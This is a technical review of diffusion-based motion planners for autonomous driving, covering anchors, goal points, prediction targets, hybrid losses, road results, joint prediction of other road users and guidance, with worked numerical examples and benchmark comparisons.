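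The car's own state and the route matter too. *DiffE2E* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a diffusion planner on Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes with dense traffic. Removing the car's state from the input cut the Driving Score from 82.9 to 68.9, and removing the navigation command cut it to 69.6. Current speed, which lets a planner do well on nuScenes without cameras, is thus also useful when the planner controls the car. Training order mattered even more. Training perception first and the decoder afterwards gave the score of 82.9, while training everything at once gave 18.2 and a car that could barely keep its lane.

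### One waypoint, noised and denoised

In the earlier example of a crate in the middle of a wide one-way street, drivers swerve 2 m to the left or right equally often. In this recording, the ego vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s and the human driver went left, so the waypoint three seconds ahead is 24 m forward and 2 m to the left. Planners rescale such coordinates so that the same amount of noise suits both directions. Dividing the forward distance by 30 m and the sideways distance by 2 m gives (0.80, 1.00).

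Training picks a noise level. Write $a$ for the weight on the clean waypoint and $s$ for the weight on the noise, with $a^2+s^2=1$ (in the earlier notation, $a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$). With $a=0.6$, $s=0.8$ and a noise draw of (0.5, −0.4), the noisy waypoint is

$$0.6\,(0.80,\ 1.00) + 0.8\,(0.5,\ -0.4) = (0.88,\ 0.28),$$

which is 26.4 m forward and only 0.56 m to the left. The network receives this point, the noise level and the scene features, and training pushes its output towards (0.80, 1.00).

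To go back, DiffusionDrive and many other planners use a deterministic update called DDIM, which adds no fresh noise and can skip most of the steps. The network guesses the clean waypoint $\hat x$. That guess implies a noise value, $\hat\epsilon = (x - a\hat x)/s$. The planner then mixes the two again at a lower noise level, with weights $a'$ and $s'$:

$$x' = a'\hat x + s'\hat\epsilon .$$

The table shows the waypoint through two such steps, from $a=0.6$ to 0.96 and then to 1, using the best possible guess at each point. The forward distance is the same in all recordings, so the forward guess is always 0.80. The sideways guess is $\tanh(ax/s^2)$, the earlier crate formula in the new units.

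| Stage | Scaled values | In metres (forward, left) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded waypoint | (0.80, 1.00) | 24.0, 2.00 |
| After noising, $a=0.6$ | (0.88, 0.28) | 26.4, 0.56 |
| Guess in step 1 | (0.80, 0.26) | 24.0, 0.51 |
| After step 1, $a=0.96$ | (0.91, 0.29) | 27.2, 0.58 |
| Guess in step 2, the output | (0.80, 1.00) | 24.0, 2.00 |

The sideways value hardly changes between the second row and the fourth, but the guess goes from half a metre to a full swerve. In step 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, so a value of 0.28 is consistent with passing the crate on either side. By step 2 the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.28, and the value would fit a swerve to the right only if the noise draw were 4.5 standard deviations from zero. A real decoder does this for all waypoints at once, so neighbouring waypoints help determine which side the car passes on.

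### Where denoising starts

At driving time there is no recording to add noise to, so ordinary diffusion starts from pure noise, $a=0$. If the random sideways value is 0.28 again and the planner takes its two steps at $a=0$ and $a=0.6$, it ends 0.41 m to the left, in the crate. More steps would fix this but would take longer.

Liao and colleagues measured how much diffusion slows a planner by replacing the output layers of TransFuser, which regresses one trajectory, with ordinary diffusion. PDMS rose from 84.0 to 84.6, but the 20 denoising steps took 130 ms on a desktop graphics card, and the whole system slowed from 60 frames per second to 7. Different noise draws also gave nearly the same trajectory. The diversity score, which is 1 minus the average overlap between each trajectory and the union of all of them, was 11%.

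DiffusionDrive therefore starts from anchors, which are typical trajectories. Liao and colleagues obtained them by grouping the human trajectories in the training set into 20 clusters and taking the cluster centres. They add noise to the anchors only up to step 50 of 1,000. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, $a$ is still 0.985 at that step and $s$ is 0.17, which in the example is about 0.3 m of noise sideways and 5 m along the road. An anchor that passes 1.6 m to the left of the crate is already on one side of it, and one denoising step moves it to 2 m.

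During training, the network receives all 20 noisy anchors and returns 20 trajectories, each with a score. The anchor closest to the recorded drive counts as the correct one. One loss penalizes the distance between that anchor's trajectory and the recording, and another trains the scores to pick that anchor. When driving, the planner runs two denoising steps and outputs the trajectory with the highest score.

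This planner reached a PDMS of 88.1 with two denoising steps, at 45 frames per second. Adding the anchors and the short schedule to the earlier diffusion baseline raised PDMS from 84.6 to 85.7 and diversity from 11% to 70%. The decoder with the BEV lookup added the remaining 2.4 points, so it contributed more to the PDMS gain than the anchors did. One denoising step scores 87.9, and a third step gives no improvement over two.

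*GoalFlow* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates trajectories from noise, but first chooses where the trajectory should end. It clusters the end points of recorded trajectories into 4,096 or 8,192 goal points, each with a position and a heading. A network scores each goal point on how close it is to where the human would end up, and on whether a car there would have all four corners on the drivable area. A flow-matching decoder conditioned on the best goal point then generates 128 or 256 trajectories, and a simple formula picks one that ends near the goal and makes good progress. Because the chosen goal may be wrong, the planner also generates a trajectory without it, and follows that trajectory if the two differ strongly.

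The steps of their ablation show what each part is worth:

- flow matching without a goal: 85.6
- with a goal chosen by distance: 88.5
- with the drivable-area score as well: 89.4
- with the final selection among candidates: 90.3

Xing and colleagues' planner scored 88.9 with one denoising step and 90.3 with five. When they supplied the end point of the human drive as the goal, it scored 92.1, so a perfect goal scorer would add less than 2 points. The planner was very sensitive to the size of the starting noise, and its score fell from 90.3 at a standard deviation of 0.1 to 49.0 at 0.2. At 0.3, the trajectories lost any coherent shape.

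GoalFlow's 90.3 is hard to compare with DiffusionDrive's 88.1 because GoalFlow uses a larger image network, V2-99, with 97 million parameters against 22 million for DiffusionDrive's ResNet-34. Some later papers treat GoalFlow's published ResNet-34 score, 85.7, as the fair comparison, but that version also has a much narrower transformer and no final selection. At the same narrow width, V2-99 scored only 86.5, so most of the gain came from widening the transformer. Neither the 90.3 nor the 85.7 shows the effect of the goal point alone.

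A planner can also compute a rough plan and then refine it. *DiffRefiner* (Yin, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses a light transformer to shift 20 anchors to suit the scene, adds noise to the results, and refines them with a diffusion decoder that attends to the drivable area and other road users. It scored an EPDMS of 86.2 with ResNet-34 and 87.4 with V2-99 on navtest, and a Driving Score of 87.1 on Bench2Drive. The refinement stage raised EPDMS by 1.2 points over a planner with only the first stage. Replacing it with a refiner trained by regression without noise lowered the score to 78.3. One, two and five denoising steps all scored 86.2, so the benefit seems to come from training on noisy plans, and repeated denoising adds little.

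| Start | Planner | Image network | Steps | navtest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Baseline of Liao and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 20 | PDMS 84.6 |
| Anchors | DiffusionDrive | ResNet-34 | 2 | PDMS 88.1 |
| Noise plus a goal point | GoalFlow | V2-99 | 5 | PDMS 90.3 |
| Pure noise | DiffE2E | V2-99 | 2 | PDMS 92.7 |
| Rough plan | DiffRefiner | ResNet-34 | 1 | EPDMS 86.2 |

DiffE2E, which starts from pure noise, has the highest PDMS in the table. Its decoder generates the trajectory by diffusion and, in the same pass, predicts other quantities by supervised learning, including a speed class (braking, walking speed, slow or fast). On Longest6, this combination scored 82.9, while diffusion alone scored 70.1, no better than supervised learning alone at 70.3.

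### Which quantity the network predicts

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean waypoint, so in the worked example the network could output either (0.5, −0.4) or (0.80, 1.00). It could also output the diffusion velocity $v = a\epsilon - s x_0$, here (−0.34, −1.04). Training can convert the output into either of the other two quantities before computing the loss. That makes nine combinations of output and loss, and Zheng and colleagues trained all of them for 20,000 steps. Their open-loop score, from 0 to 100, combines distance to the recorded drive, smoothness and collisions.

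| Loss computed on | Network predicts clean trajectory | Network predicts diffusion velocity | Network predicts noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trajectory | 75.3 ± 8.5 | 35.6 ± 1.0 | 11.4 ± 0.5 |
| Diffusion velocity | 63.5 ± 8.6 | 53.9 ± 0.9 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Noise | 63.8 ± 8.6 | 45.2 ± 2.8 | 51.1 ± 4.7 |

They attribute this to the simplicity of a trajectory. Its coordinates are correlated because a car cannot jump sideways between waypoints, so a few quantities, such as speed and curvature, describe most of it. Noise has no such structure, so a network needs more capacity to predict it. Predicting noise also tends to leave jitter in the trajectory, because the network has to estimate very faint noise in the last denoising steps.

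The two collapsed cells have a more mechanical cause. Converting predicted noise into a clean waypoint requires dividing by $a$, which multiplies any error in the noise by $s/a$. This factor is 1.3 at $a=0.6$ but 10 at $a=0.1$, near the start of denoising, where an error of 0.1 in the forward noise becomes an error of 30 m. The loss squares the error, so a few very noisy training examples outweigh all the rest. Converting noise into diffusion velocity has the same problem.

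The ± figures are standard deviations over three evaluations. Predicting the clean trajectory clearly beats predicting noise with the losses that collapsed, but the matching loss (75.3) leads the other two losses in the first column (about 64) by little more than one standard deviation, so its advantage is less certain. Zhao, Fan and colleagues also found that predicting the trajectory worked better than predicting noise in a closed-loop test. DiffE2E's Driving Score was 82.9 when it predicted the trajectory and 20.1 when it predicted the noise. When it predicted the noise, the car completed only 27% of its routes on average.

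### Waypoints, velocities or both

A decoder can output a trajectory as positions or as the vehicle's velocities in metres per second, which the computer adds up into positions. Zheng and colleagues found that positions gave a better overall path but jerky speeds. With waypoints 0.2 s apart, placing one 5 cm too far forward and the next 5 cm too far back makes the speed between them wrong by 0.5 m/s. Velocities gave smooth, nearly human motion but larger distance errors, because a small constant velocity error accumulates. Velocities are also numerically easier to learn, since they stay in a narrow range while positions grow along the trajectory.

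Their solution is a hybrid loss. The network outputs velocities $\hat v$, and training penalises both the velocity error and the resulting position error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \hat v - v\rVert^2 + \omega\,\lVert \Delta t\, M(\hat v - v)\rVert^2\Big], \qquad \omega = 0.1 .$$

Here $v$ is the recorded velocity, $\Delta t$ the time between waypoints, and $M$ a triangular matrix of ones that adds up the velocities so far.

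Suppose a four-second plan has eight velocities 0.5 s apart, each off by $e = 0.2$ m/s. The car ends up in the right place if the errors alternate in sign, but 0.8 m off if they all have the same sign. A plain velocity loss is $8e^2$ in both cases, whereas the hybrid loss is $8.1e^2$ for the alternating errors and $13.1e^2$ for the same-sign errors.

An extra loss term often changes what a diffusion model learns, and this one does not. Without the extra term, the best output is the mean, $m$, of the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy one. The hybrid loss equals $(\hat v - v)^\top P(\hat v - v)$ with $P = I + \omega\,\Delta t^2 M^\top M$. Averaged over the possible trajectories, it becomes

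$$(\hat v - m)^\top P\,(\hat v - m) + \text{a constant}.$$

Because $P$ is positive definite, the first term is zero at $\hat v = m$ and positive everywhere else. The best output is therefore still $m$, the same mean as without the extra term. The extra term does change how strongly training penalises each kind of error, which matters because no real network reaches the optimum.

Other common losses lack this property. An absolute-error loss, which DiffusionDrive and GoalFlow use, pulls the output towards a median, and a collision penalty inside the loss pulls the output away from what human drivers did. Zheng and colleagues also cut off the gradient beyond a window of recent time steps, so that early velocities do not receive most of the correction, but their proof does not cover this change.

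### Results on the road

*An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier diffusion planners, including DiffusionDrive, ran only on replayed data or in Python simulators, never in a production driving system with real-time limits. Zheng and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi EV, ran their diffusion planner in a car. It uses six denoising steps, easily produces 10 plans per second, and its output is only lightly smoothed.

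They designed the metrics and ran the test themselves on a fixed urban route, which each model drove twice. The testers marked six kinds of manoeuvre: moving off, following a car to a stop, changing lane for navigation, yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, yielding to cross traffic, and turning. A manoeuvre failed if the human took over. The success rate is a weighted mean, with half the weight on following and lane changes. The stability score depends on how often, per 100 km, the car strayed from the lane centre or drove at an abnormal speed. It is 100 with no such events and 0 with 40 or more of each. The overall score is the average of success and stability.

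| Model, each row adding to the one before | Training frames | Open-loop score | Success | Stability | Overall road score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction | 20 million | 51.1 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Clean-trajectory prediction | 20 million | 75.3 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Velocities instead of waypoints | 20 million | 84.4 | 34.7 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Hybrid loss | 20 million | 85.1 | 61.9 | 53.9 | 57.9 |
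| More data | 50 million | 86.1 | 70.6 | 59.0 | 64.8 |
| Still more data | 70 million | 88.9 | 71.2 | 79.5 | 75.4 |

The change that helped most in the open-loop test was not the one that helped most on the road. Switching from noise to clean-trajectory prediction raised the open-loop score by 24 points and the road score by fewer than 4. The hybrid loss raised the open-loop score only from 84.4 to 85.1, but the road score from 22.0 to 57.9. Zheng and colleagues attribute the larger road gain to stability, since a car that holds its lane and speed is more likely to complete a manoeuvre. Their open-loop test cannot measure stability, because it never carries out a plan and it scores distance on the best of several generated trajectories.

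Increasing the data from 50 to 70 million frames barely raised the success rate, because an 18.9-point gain on navigational lane changes came with a 6.2-point loss on following a car to a stop, and the two scenarios are weighted equally. Stability rose by 20 points. A later stage of reinforcement learning brought the overall score to 76.2.

Zheng and colleagues report a tenfold improvement, from 7.8 to 75.4, but the starting model was very weak. With the final model, a human still took over in more than a quarter of the marked cases, weighted by manoeuvre. The testing covered 200 km, the road scores have no error bars, and traffic differs from one lap to the next, so the 36-point gain from the hybrid loss is convincing but differences of a point or two are meaningless. How this planner would compare with DiffusionDrive on the same road is unknown, because the table contains only versions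 of their own model.

### One mode at 100,000 frames

Diffusion can represent several good outcomes, but the training data have to contain them. Zheng and colleagues trained the same planner on datasets of 100,000 to 20 million frames and generated several trajectories for each scene. They measured the spread as the average distance of the end points from their centre. At 100,000 frames, about the size of NAVSIM's training set, every noise draw led to almost the same trajectory. The spread grew quickly with more data, and at 20 million frames the planner produced clearly distinct manoeuvres without anchors or goal points.

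A likely reason is that each recorded scene comes with only one trajectory. If the training set contains a single street with a crate, and the driver there went left, the data has no example of going right. A network large enough to recognise the scene can learn that one answer and ignore the noise. To learn a split between left and right, it needs many similar scenes with different outcomes, too many to memorise. Zheng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this explanation, that diffusion models need enough data before they generalise.

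DiffE2E's results on NAVSIM are consistent with this. Its PDMS changes so little with the number of denoising steps that Zhao and colleagues magnified the differences ten thousand times to plot them. A planner that starts from pure noise and takes one step outputs an average of the possible trajectories. If that average scores as well as the result of several steps, the trajectory distribution probably has only one mode.

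Mode collapse on a benchmark as small as NAVSIM does not show that diffusion cannot produce varied driving trajectories. If a planner does produce varied trajectories there, the variety probably comes from something the developers supplied, such as anchors. Training a flow-matching model on one trajectory per scene also encourages it to ignore its starting noise, although *GuideFlow*, a flow-matching planner, describes flow matching as inherently mitigating mode collapse. Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests ruling out the amount of training data as the explanation before crediting flow matching with any difference in variety.

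### The disagreement over anchors

Liao and colleagues justify anchors by arguing that drivers follow a few established patterns and adjust them to the traffic, so a planner can start from those patterns. In their experiments, starting from anchors gave more varied trajectories in a tenth of the denoising steps. Anchored planners remain in use, and *BridgeGuard* (October 2026) still takes DiffusionDrive and a successor, BridgeDrive, as its examples of diffusion planning.

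*AnchDrive* (2025) notes that a fixed set of anchors cannot adapt to the scene, and adds anchors that a network generates from what it perceives. *BridgeDrive* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps anchors but argues that DiffusionDrive's use of them is mathematically inconsistent. Diffusion works because denoising reverses the noising. DiffusionDrive adds noise to an anchor that lies, say, 1.6 m to the left, then trains the network to output the recorded trajectory, which lies 2 m to the left. Adding noise to the recorded trajectory would not produce that starting point, so the update formula counts the 0.4 m gap as noise. *BridgeDrive* instead uses a diffusion bridge, a process with the anchor at one end and the clean trajectory at the other, so that the network learns the route between them.

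*DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with more direct consequences for safety. Only the anchor nearest the recorded drive receives a trajectory loss, so the other 19 get no feedback on whether their trajectories hit anything. Zou and colleagues ranked DiffusionDrive's 20 candidates in each scene by their true PDMS. The best one averaged 93.5, the best five 84.3 and the best ten 75.3, so the sixth to tenth averaged only about 66. DiffusionDrive itself scored 88.1, more than 5 points below its best candidate, because the small network that chooses among the candidates does not always pick the best one. That network is likely to choose worse in unfamiliar scenes, where a bad candidate does most harm. Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by using reinforcement learning to reward and penalise every anchor's trajectories. The average for the best ten rose to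 84.4, but variety fell from 42.3 to 30.3 on their scale.

Zheng and colleagues reject anchors and goal points. They argue that these aids hide what diffusion can do on its own, and their planner produces varied trajectories without them. But they trained on 20 million frames, compared with about 100,000 for Liao and colleagues. The two results are compatible, since anchors supply variety that a model cannot learn from a small dataset. Zheng and colleagues also did not train an anchored version on their large dataset, so they have not shown that anchors do any harm there.

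Training one network with and without anchors on datasets from 100,000 to 20 million frames, and reporting a closed-loop score and a quality score for every candidate, would settle how the benefit of anchors depends on the amount of data. Until someone runs that experiment, dataset size is the best guide to choosing a design. A team with about as much data as a public benchmark provides has good reason to start from anchors or a rough plan, provided it checks the candidates the planner did not choose. With tens of millions of frames, starting from pure noise is simpler, and it is the only one of these designs with published road results.

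## Generating other road users' motion together with the car's own

DiffusionDrive and GoalFlow generate a trajectory only for the ego vehicle. This is enough on a quiet street but fails when another driver's next move depends on what the ego vehicle does.

### A merge with a fixed forecast

The ego vehicle, which is about 5 m long, needs to move into the next lane, where cars are travelling at 8 m/s with 10 m between them. Merging would leave about 2.5 m in front and behind. Most drivers slow down when someone starts to move across, which widens the gap.

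When a planner forecasts traffic before it has a plan for the ego vehicle, the forecast shows the traffic continuing as it is. Every merging plan then fails the collision check, so the ego vehicle waits, and the same thing happens a second later. Researchers call this the frozen robot problem. The forecast is correct, because other drivers do not make room for a car that is not trying to merge, so a more accurate forecast would not help.

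The same method can also make the car too aggressive. If the forecast shows the car behind slowing down, the planner treats that as fixed and pulls in, even if the other driver would respond by closing the gap.

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, simulated such merges with other drivers ranging from cooperative to stubborn. The predict-then-plan version merged in 37.5% of runs. A version that used the same prediction network and search method, but predicted several possible responses to each of its candidate plans, succeeded in 75% and took 11.8 s on average instead of 13.0 s. The samples are small, with a reported 20 runs per scenario, though a 37.5% success rate is possible with 16 runs and not with 20.

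### Marginal, joint and conditional prediction

Take 100 recorded merge attempts, with invented counts:

| | Other car makes room | Other car holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego driver merges | 40 | 0 |
| Ego driver waits | 10 | 50 |

Marginal prediction forecasts each road user separately. In this example, the ego driver merges with probability 0.4 and the other car holds its speed with probability 0.5. If the two are sampled independently, the ego car merges in front of the other car while that car holds its speed in 20% of samples, although this never happened in the recordings.

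Joint prediction gives a probability to each combination, so it never produces that collision. Conditional prediction takes the ego vehicle's action as given and forecasts the response. If the ego driver merges, the other car makes room in 40 cases out of 40. With $x$ for the ego trajectory, $y$ for the others' and $c$ for the scene, the two are related by

$$p(x, y \mid c) = p(x \mid c)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

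A joint model can propose the ego vehicle's plan itself, while a conditional model must be given one to respond to. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls forecasts passive if they ignore the ego vehicle's future actions, because they miss the reactions those actions cause.

### Denoising all the trajectories at once

Diffusion suits joint prediction because the sample can be any array of numbers, including one with a row for each road user. *MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023), an early example from Waymo, starts with a noisy trajectory for each road user. In every block of the denoising network, these trajectories attend to one another and then to the scene, so each partly denoised trajectory can adjust to the others.

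MotionDiffuser, a diffusion model that predicts road users' motion jointly, was tested on recorded pairs of interacting road users. In its most likely forecast, the two overlapped in 3.6% of scenes, compared with 6.1% for Wayformer, a predictor with the same scene encoder but no diffusion. Most of the improvement probably comes from modelling the pair jointly, because JFP, a joint predictor without diffusion, reached 3.0%.

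MotionDiffuser only made forecasts. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, used the same idea to drive. Their Diffusion Planner denoises the ego vehicle's plan together with the trajectories of the 10 nearest vehicles:

$$x^{(0)} = \begin{bmatrix} x_{\text{ego}}^{1} & \cdots & x_{\text{ego}}^{80} \\ x_{\text{neighbour 1}}^{1} & \cdots & x_{\text{neighbour 1}}^{80} \\ \vdots & & \vdots \\ x_{\text{neighbour 10}}^{1} & \cdots & x_{\text{neighbour 10}}^{80} \end{bmatrix}$$

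Each entry holds four numbers for position and heading, and the 80 columns cover 8 s. The network therefore turns 3,520 random numbers into one future for 11 vehicles.

Its inputs are the last 2 s of motion of up to 32 vehicles, the surrounding lanes with their speed limits and traffic lights, static objects and the route. They exclude the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, because including them lowered the score on one nuPlan test set from 89.2 to 78.7.

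Small networks condense each vehicle's history and each lane into a vector, and a transformer combines the vectors. The decoder has one token per vehicle. In each of its three blocks, these tokens attend to one another and then to the encoded scene, while the route and the noise level adjust every layer. The network is trained to predict clean trajectories, with the same squared-error loss for the car's own plan and the forecasts of other vehicles. It generates each plan in ten denoising steps and produces about 20 plans per second on a workstation graphics card.

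The table shows nuPlan scores, from 0 to 100, in replayed and reactive traffic. Val14 contains ordinary scenes, and Test14-hard contains the scenes where the rule-based planner PDM-Closed did worst.

| Planner | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, replayed | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 75.99 | 69.22 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 94.26 | 92.90 | 78.87 | 82.00 |
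| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 |

The refinement makes shifted copies of the planner's output, scores them with rules close to nuPlan's own and picks the best. Diffusion Planner beat the other learned planners on Val14 without it. Refinement raised its score by 3 to 4 points in replayed traffic and by 10 to 13 in reactive traffic. If joint generation worked as intended, the rules should have helped least in reactive traffic.

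### Guidance step by step

A diffusion planner reproduces what drivers did, including their mistakes. Guidance steers the denoising steps at driving time, without retraining, using a penalty called an energy, $E$. The aim is to sample from the drivers' distribution multiplied by $e^{-E}$, so that high-energy plans become rare.

The denoising network already contains what this requires. The score function of a distribution is the gradient of its log probability, which points from a noisy sample towards more plausible ones. In the earlier notation, with weight $a$ on the clean trajectory, weight $s$ on the noise and the network's clean guess $\hat x$, it is

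$$\nabla_x \log q(x) = \frac{a\hat x - x}{s^2}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication by $e^{-E}$ into a subtraction, so guidance subtracts the gradient $\nabla_x E(\hat x)$ from this score. It evaluates the energy on the clean guess, because the distance between two noisy trajectories means little. The gradient is with respect to the noisy input, so the computer has to differentiate through the energy and the denoising network. Solving for the clean guess gives

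$$\hat x' = \hat x - \frac{s^2}{a}\,\nabla_x E(\hat x).$$

The denoising step then continues with $\hat x'$ in place of $\hat x$.

Suppose merging drivers travel 24 m on average in 3 s, with a standard deviation of 3 m, and that travelling 24 m would leave a 2 m gap to the car in front. The energy is $w(1 - D/5)$ when the gap $D$ is below 5 m and zero otherwise. The table shows the waypoint over two steps, at $a=0.6$ and $a=0.96$, using the best possible guess and starting from the noisy value that corresponds to an average driver.

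| Position after 3 s (m) | No guidance | $w=1$ | $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, guess after guidance | 24.0 | 22.2 | 6.1 |
| Step 2, network's new guess | 24.0 | 23.9 | 22.5 |
| Step 2, output after guidance | 24.0 | 22.2 | 6.4 |

With $w=1$ the gap grows to 3.8 m. The network's next prediction moves back towards how people drive, which cancels most of the first guidance adjustment, so guidance in the late steps matters most.

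With $w=10$ the car ends up at 6.4 m. To stop there from 8 m/s, it would have to brake at 5 m/s², which none of these drivers did. Moving 3 m would have removed the penalty entirely, but the step overshoots because the gradient gives only the slope at the current guess. After the last step, no further denoising pulls the sample back to the data. Exact weighting by $e^{-E}$ would give about 20 m on average.

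Diffusion Planner's collision energy depends on the distance between the ego vehicle and each neighbour at every future moment. It is constant beyond a set distance and rises as the gap closes, slowly at first and then steeply. The speed energy compares the average planned speed with a target range, and the drivable-area energy measures how far each waypoint lies outside the lane. Developers can add these energies together, which is sometimes necessary. In one scene, collision guidance alone sent the car off the road to avoid a vehicle coming up from behind, and adding the drivable-area energy kept it on the road. The printed formula for the comfort energy penalises jerk below the limit instead of above it, so its sign needs checking before reimplementation.

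Zheng and colleagues show guidance in individual scenes, and Jiang and colleagues measured its side effects with MotionDiffuser. They required every sample to end where the recorded vehicle ended. Adjusting finished samples to meet this requirement cut the average end-point error to 0.07 m but raised the average error along the path from 3.2 m to 5.4 m. Guidance during denoising left an end-point error of 0.75 m and reduced the path error to 2.2 m. A separate energy that pushes vehicles apart cut overlaps from 5.9% to 0.8% but raised the error of the best sample from 1.26 m to 1.36 m. Guidance makes collisions rarer but doesn't rule them out, so a planner still needs a hard safety check on its output.

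### Searching without gradients

Guidance needs an energy with a useful gradient, and many driving rules have none. Crossing a stop line, for example, is either a violation or not. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-ES*, replace the gradient with an evolutionary search:

1. A diffusion model generates 128 trajectories without looking at the scene.
2. A simulator drives each one and scores it with nuPlan-like rules.
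3. The search draws a new set from the 128, favouring high scores.
4. It adds a little noise to each and denoises it again, which produces a slightly different but still realistic trajectory.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat 20 times with less and less noise, and the best trajectory wins.

Diffusion-ES can use any computer program as its scoring function, because it never differentiates that function. It scored 92 on reactive Val14, the same as PDM-Closed, while a plain diffusion policy that took the scene as input scored 50. (A table in the Diffusion Planner paper labels these two results as Diffusion-ES with and without a language model, but Diffusion-ES did not need a language model to reach 92.) In 14 lane-following scenes with a differentiable reward, the lane error was 1.22 with gradient guidance and 0.61 with Diffusion-ES.

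The search took 5.9 s per plan. A smaller population and fewer steps cut this to 0.5 s but lowered the score to 91. The scoring also assumes that other cars hold their speed whatever the ego vehicle does. A planner with the weakness shown in the merge example can therefore match the best score on Val14, which suggests that Val14 hardly tests interaction.

### Does joint generation improve driving?

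Another weakness of planners is that they often sample several futures and then act on only one. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generates three versions of the next 4 s for the ego vehicle and its neighbours, then continues each in three different ways up to 8 s. The sampler keeps the first 4 s fixed and denoises only the rest, so the three continuations share the same first half. In a merge, the ego vehicle might draw level with the gap in every version, then pull in if the other driver makes room and drop back if not. The planner picks the plan with the best average score over the three futures, so that it remains acceptable if the other driver refuses. The average gives each future the same weight, however unlikely it is.

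Without refinement, CoPlanner scored 79.0 on reactive Val14, compared with 75.3 for a Diffusion Planner that Zhong and colleagues retrained on the same data. The published Diffusion Planner scored 82.8, so the drop from retraining was larger than CoPlanner's gain. With refinement, the two planners scored 93.13 and 92.90 on reactive Val14, and Diffusion Planner led on Test14-hard by 82.0 to 78.6. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports larger gains over Diffusion Planner in reactive traffic (4.7 points on Val14 and 5.4 on Test14-hard), but attributes them to turning samples into a better executed plan.

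These comparisons are only between joint planners, so they do not measure the value of joint generation. Zheng and colleagues did vary the number of neighbours whose motion Diffusion Planner generates, and found that generating too many made the ego vehicle's plan worse.

The clearest test of reactive forecasts comes from a planner that keeps prediction separate. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, build five rough plans from the map, predict how traffic would respond to each, and then improve each plan by a search that stays close to the original, so that the prediction remains valid. They swapped the forecasts and kept everything else:

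| Forecast of other cars | Test14-hard, reactive | 30 lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, responds to the ego plan | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Learned, ignores the ego plan | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Constant velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Conditioning on the ego plan made no difference on Test14-hard but raised the score by about 4 points on the lane-change scenes from interPlan, a set of altered nuPlan scenes with dense traffic and unusual obstacles. There are only 30 of these lane-change scenes, so a single one going from total failure to a perfect score would add 3.3 points. Removing the five rough plans lowered the score by 12 to 13 points on both Test14-hard and the lane changes.

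That agrees with an earlier experiment in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025), in which three planners that combine prediction and planning drove no better when given the true future motion of nearby road users. One of them hit a pedestrian when given the perfect forecast but avoided the same pedestrian when using its own inaccurate one. None of the learned planners in the study proposed a single lane change in a scene that required several.

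Diffusion Planner has the same gap. On the 30 lane changes it scored 26, while PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scored 62. Zheng and colleagues attribute Diffusion Planner's tendency not to move sideways to training data that consist mostly of straight driving. A joint model also cannot learn how other road users respond to manoeuvres that are rare in its training data.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that replacing driving models' wrong internal predictions of other cars with correct ones often corrected the models' plans. In near-collisions, the models identified the dangerous car too late.

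The simulated traffic also affects how planners rank. nuPlan's reactive cars adjust only their speed along their lane. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with a learned traffic model that can also swerve and yield. On Test14-hard, Diffusion Planner's score rose from 68.8 to 75.7, while PDM-Closed's fell from 75.2 to 67.3. This is the best sign so far that the standard tests underrate planners like Diffusion Planner. However, the new traffic model is also a diffusion model, so it may favor planners that drive similarly.

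### Assuming that others will yield

In the 100 merge attempts, the other car made room in all 40 cases in which the ego driver merged. A planner that predicts from this that the other car will make room whenever the planner merges is wrong, because the human drivers merged when they saw the other car starting to make room and mostly waited when it did not. If a planner merged in all 100 cases, 50 of the other drivers would be unwilling to make room, and some of them would not brake in time.

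Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, warn of this overconfidence in conditional prediction. They argue that a model should treat the ego vehicle's plan as an intervention, predicting what others would do if the plan were imposed, regardless of the signals that usually precede it.

The problem is easy to miss in joint diffusion because a sample in which the ego vehicle merges and the other car brakes looks realistic, even though the ego vehicle controls only its own trajectory. Distelzweig and colleagues make a related criticism in both papers, that joint methods treat all vehicles as pursuing a shared objective.

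Guidance can make it worse because $x$ in the equation above includes the neighbours' trajectories, so a collision penalty can be reduced by moving the other car. In the worked example with $w=1$, if the car in front has the same spread of positions as the ego vehicle, both move by about 1.8 m. The gap in the sample is then 5.5 m, but the real gap is 3.8 m unless the other driver speeds up. Developers can avoid this by applying the collision gradient only to the ego vehicle's row.

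Replanning corrects some of these errors, but only after the car has begun to act on them. *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation* (2025) notes that a jointly generated scene does not respond when the ego vehicle behaves differently than the model predicted, so the scene must be regenerated at every step.

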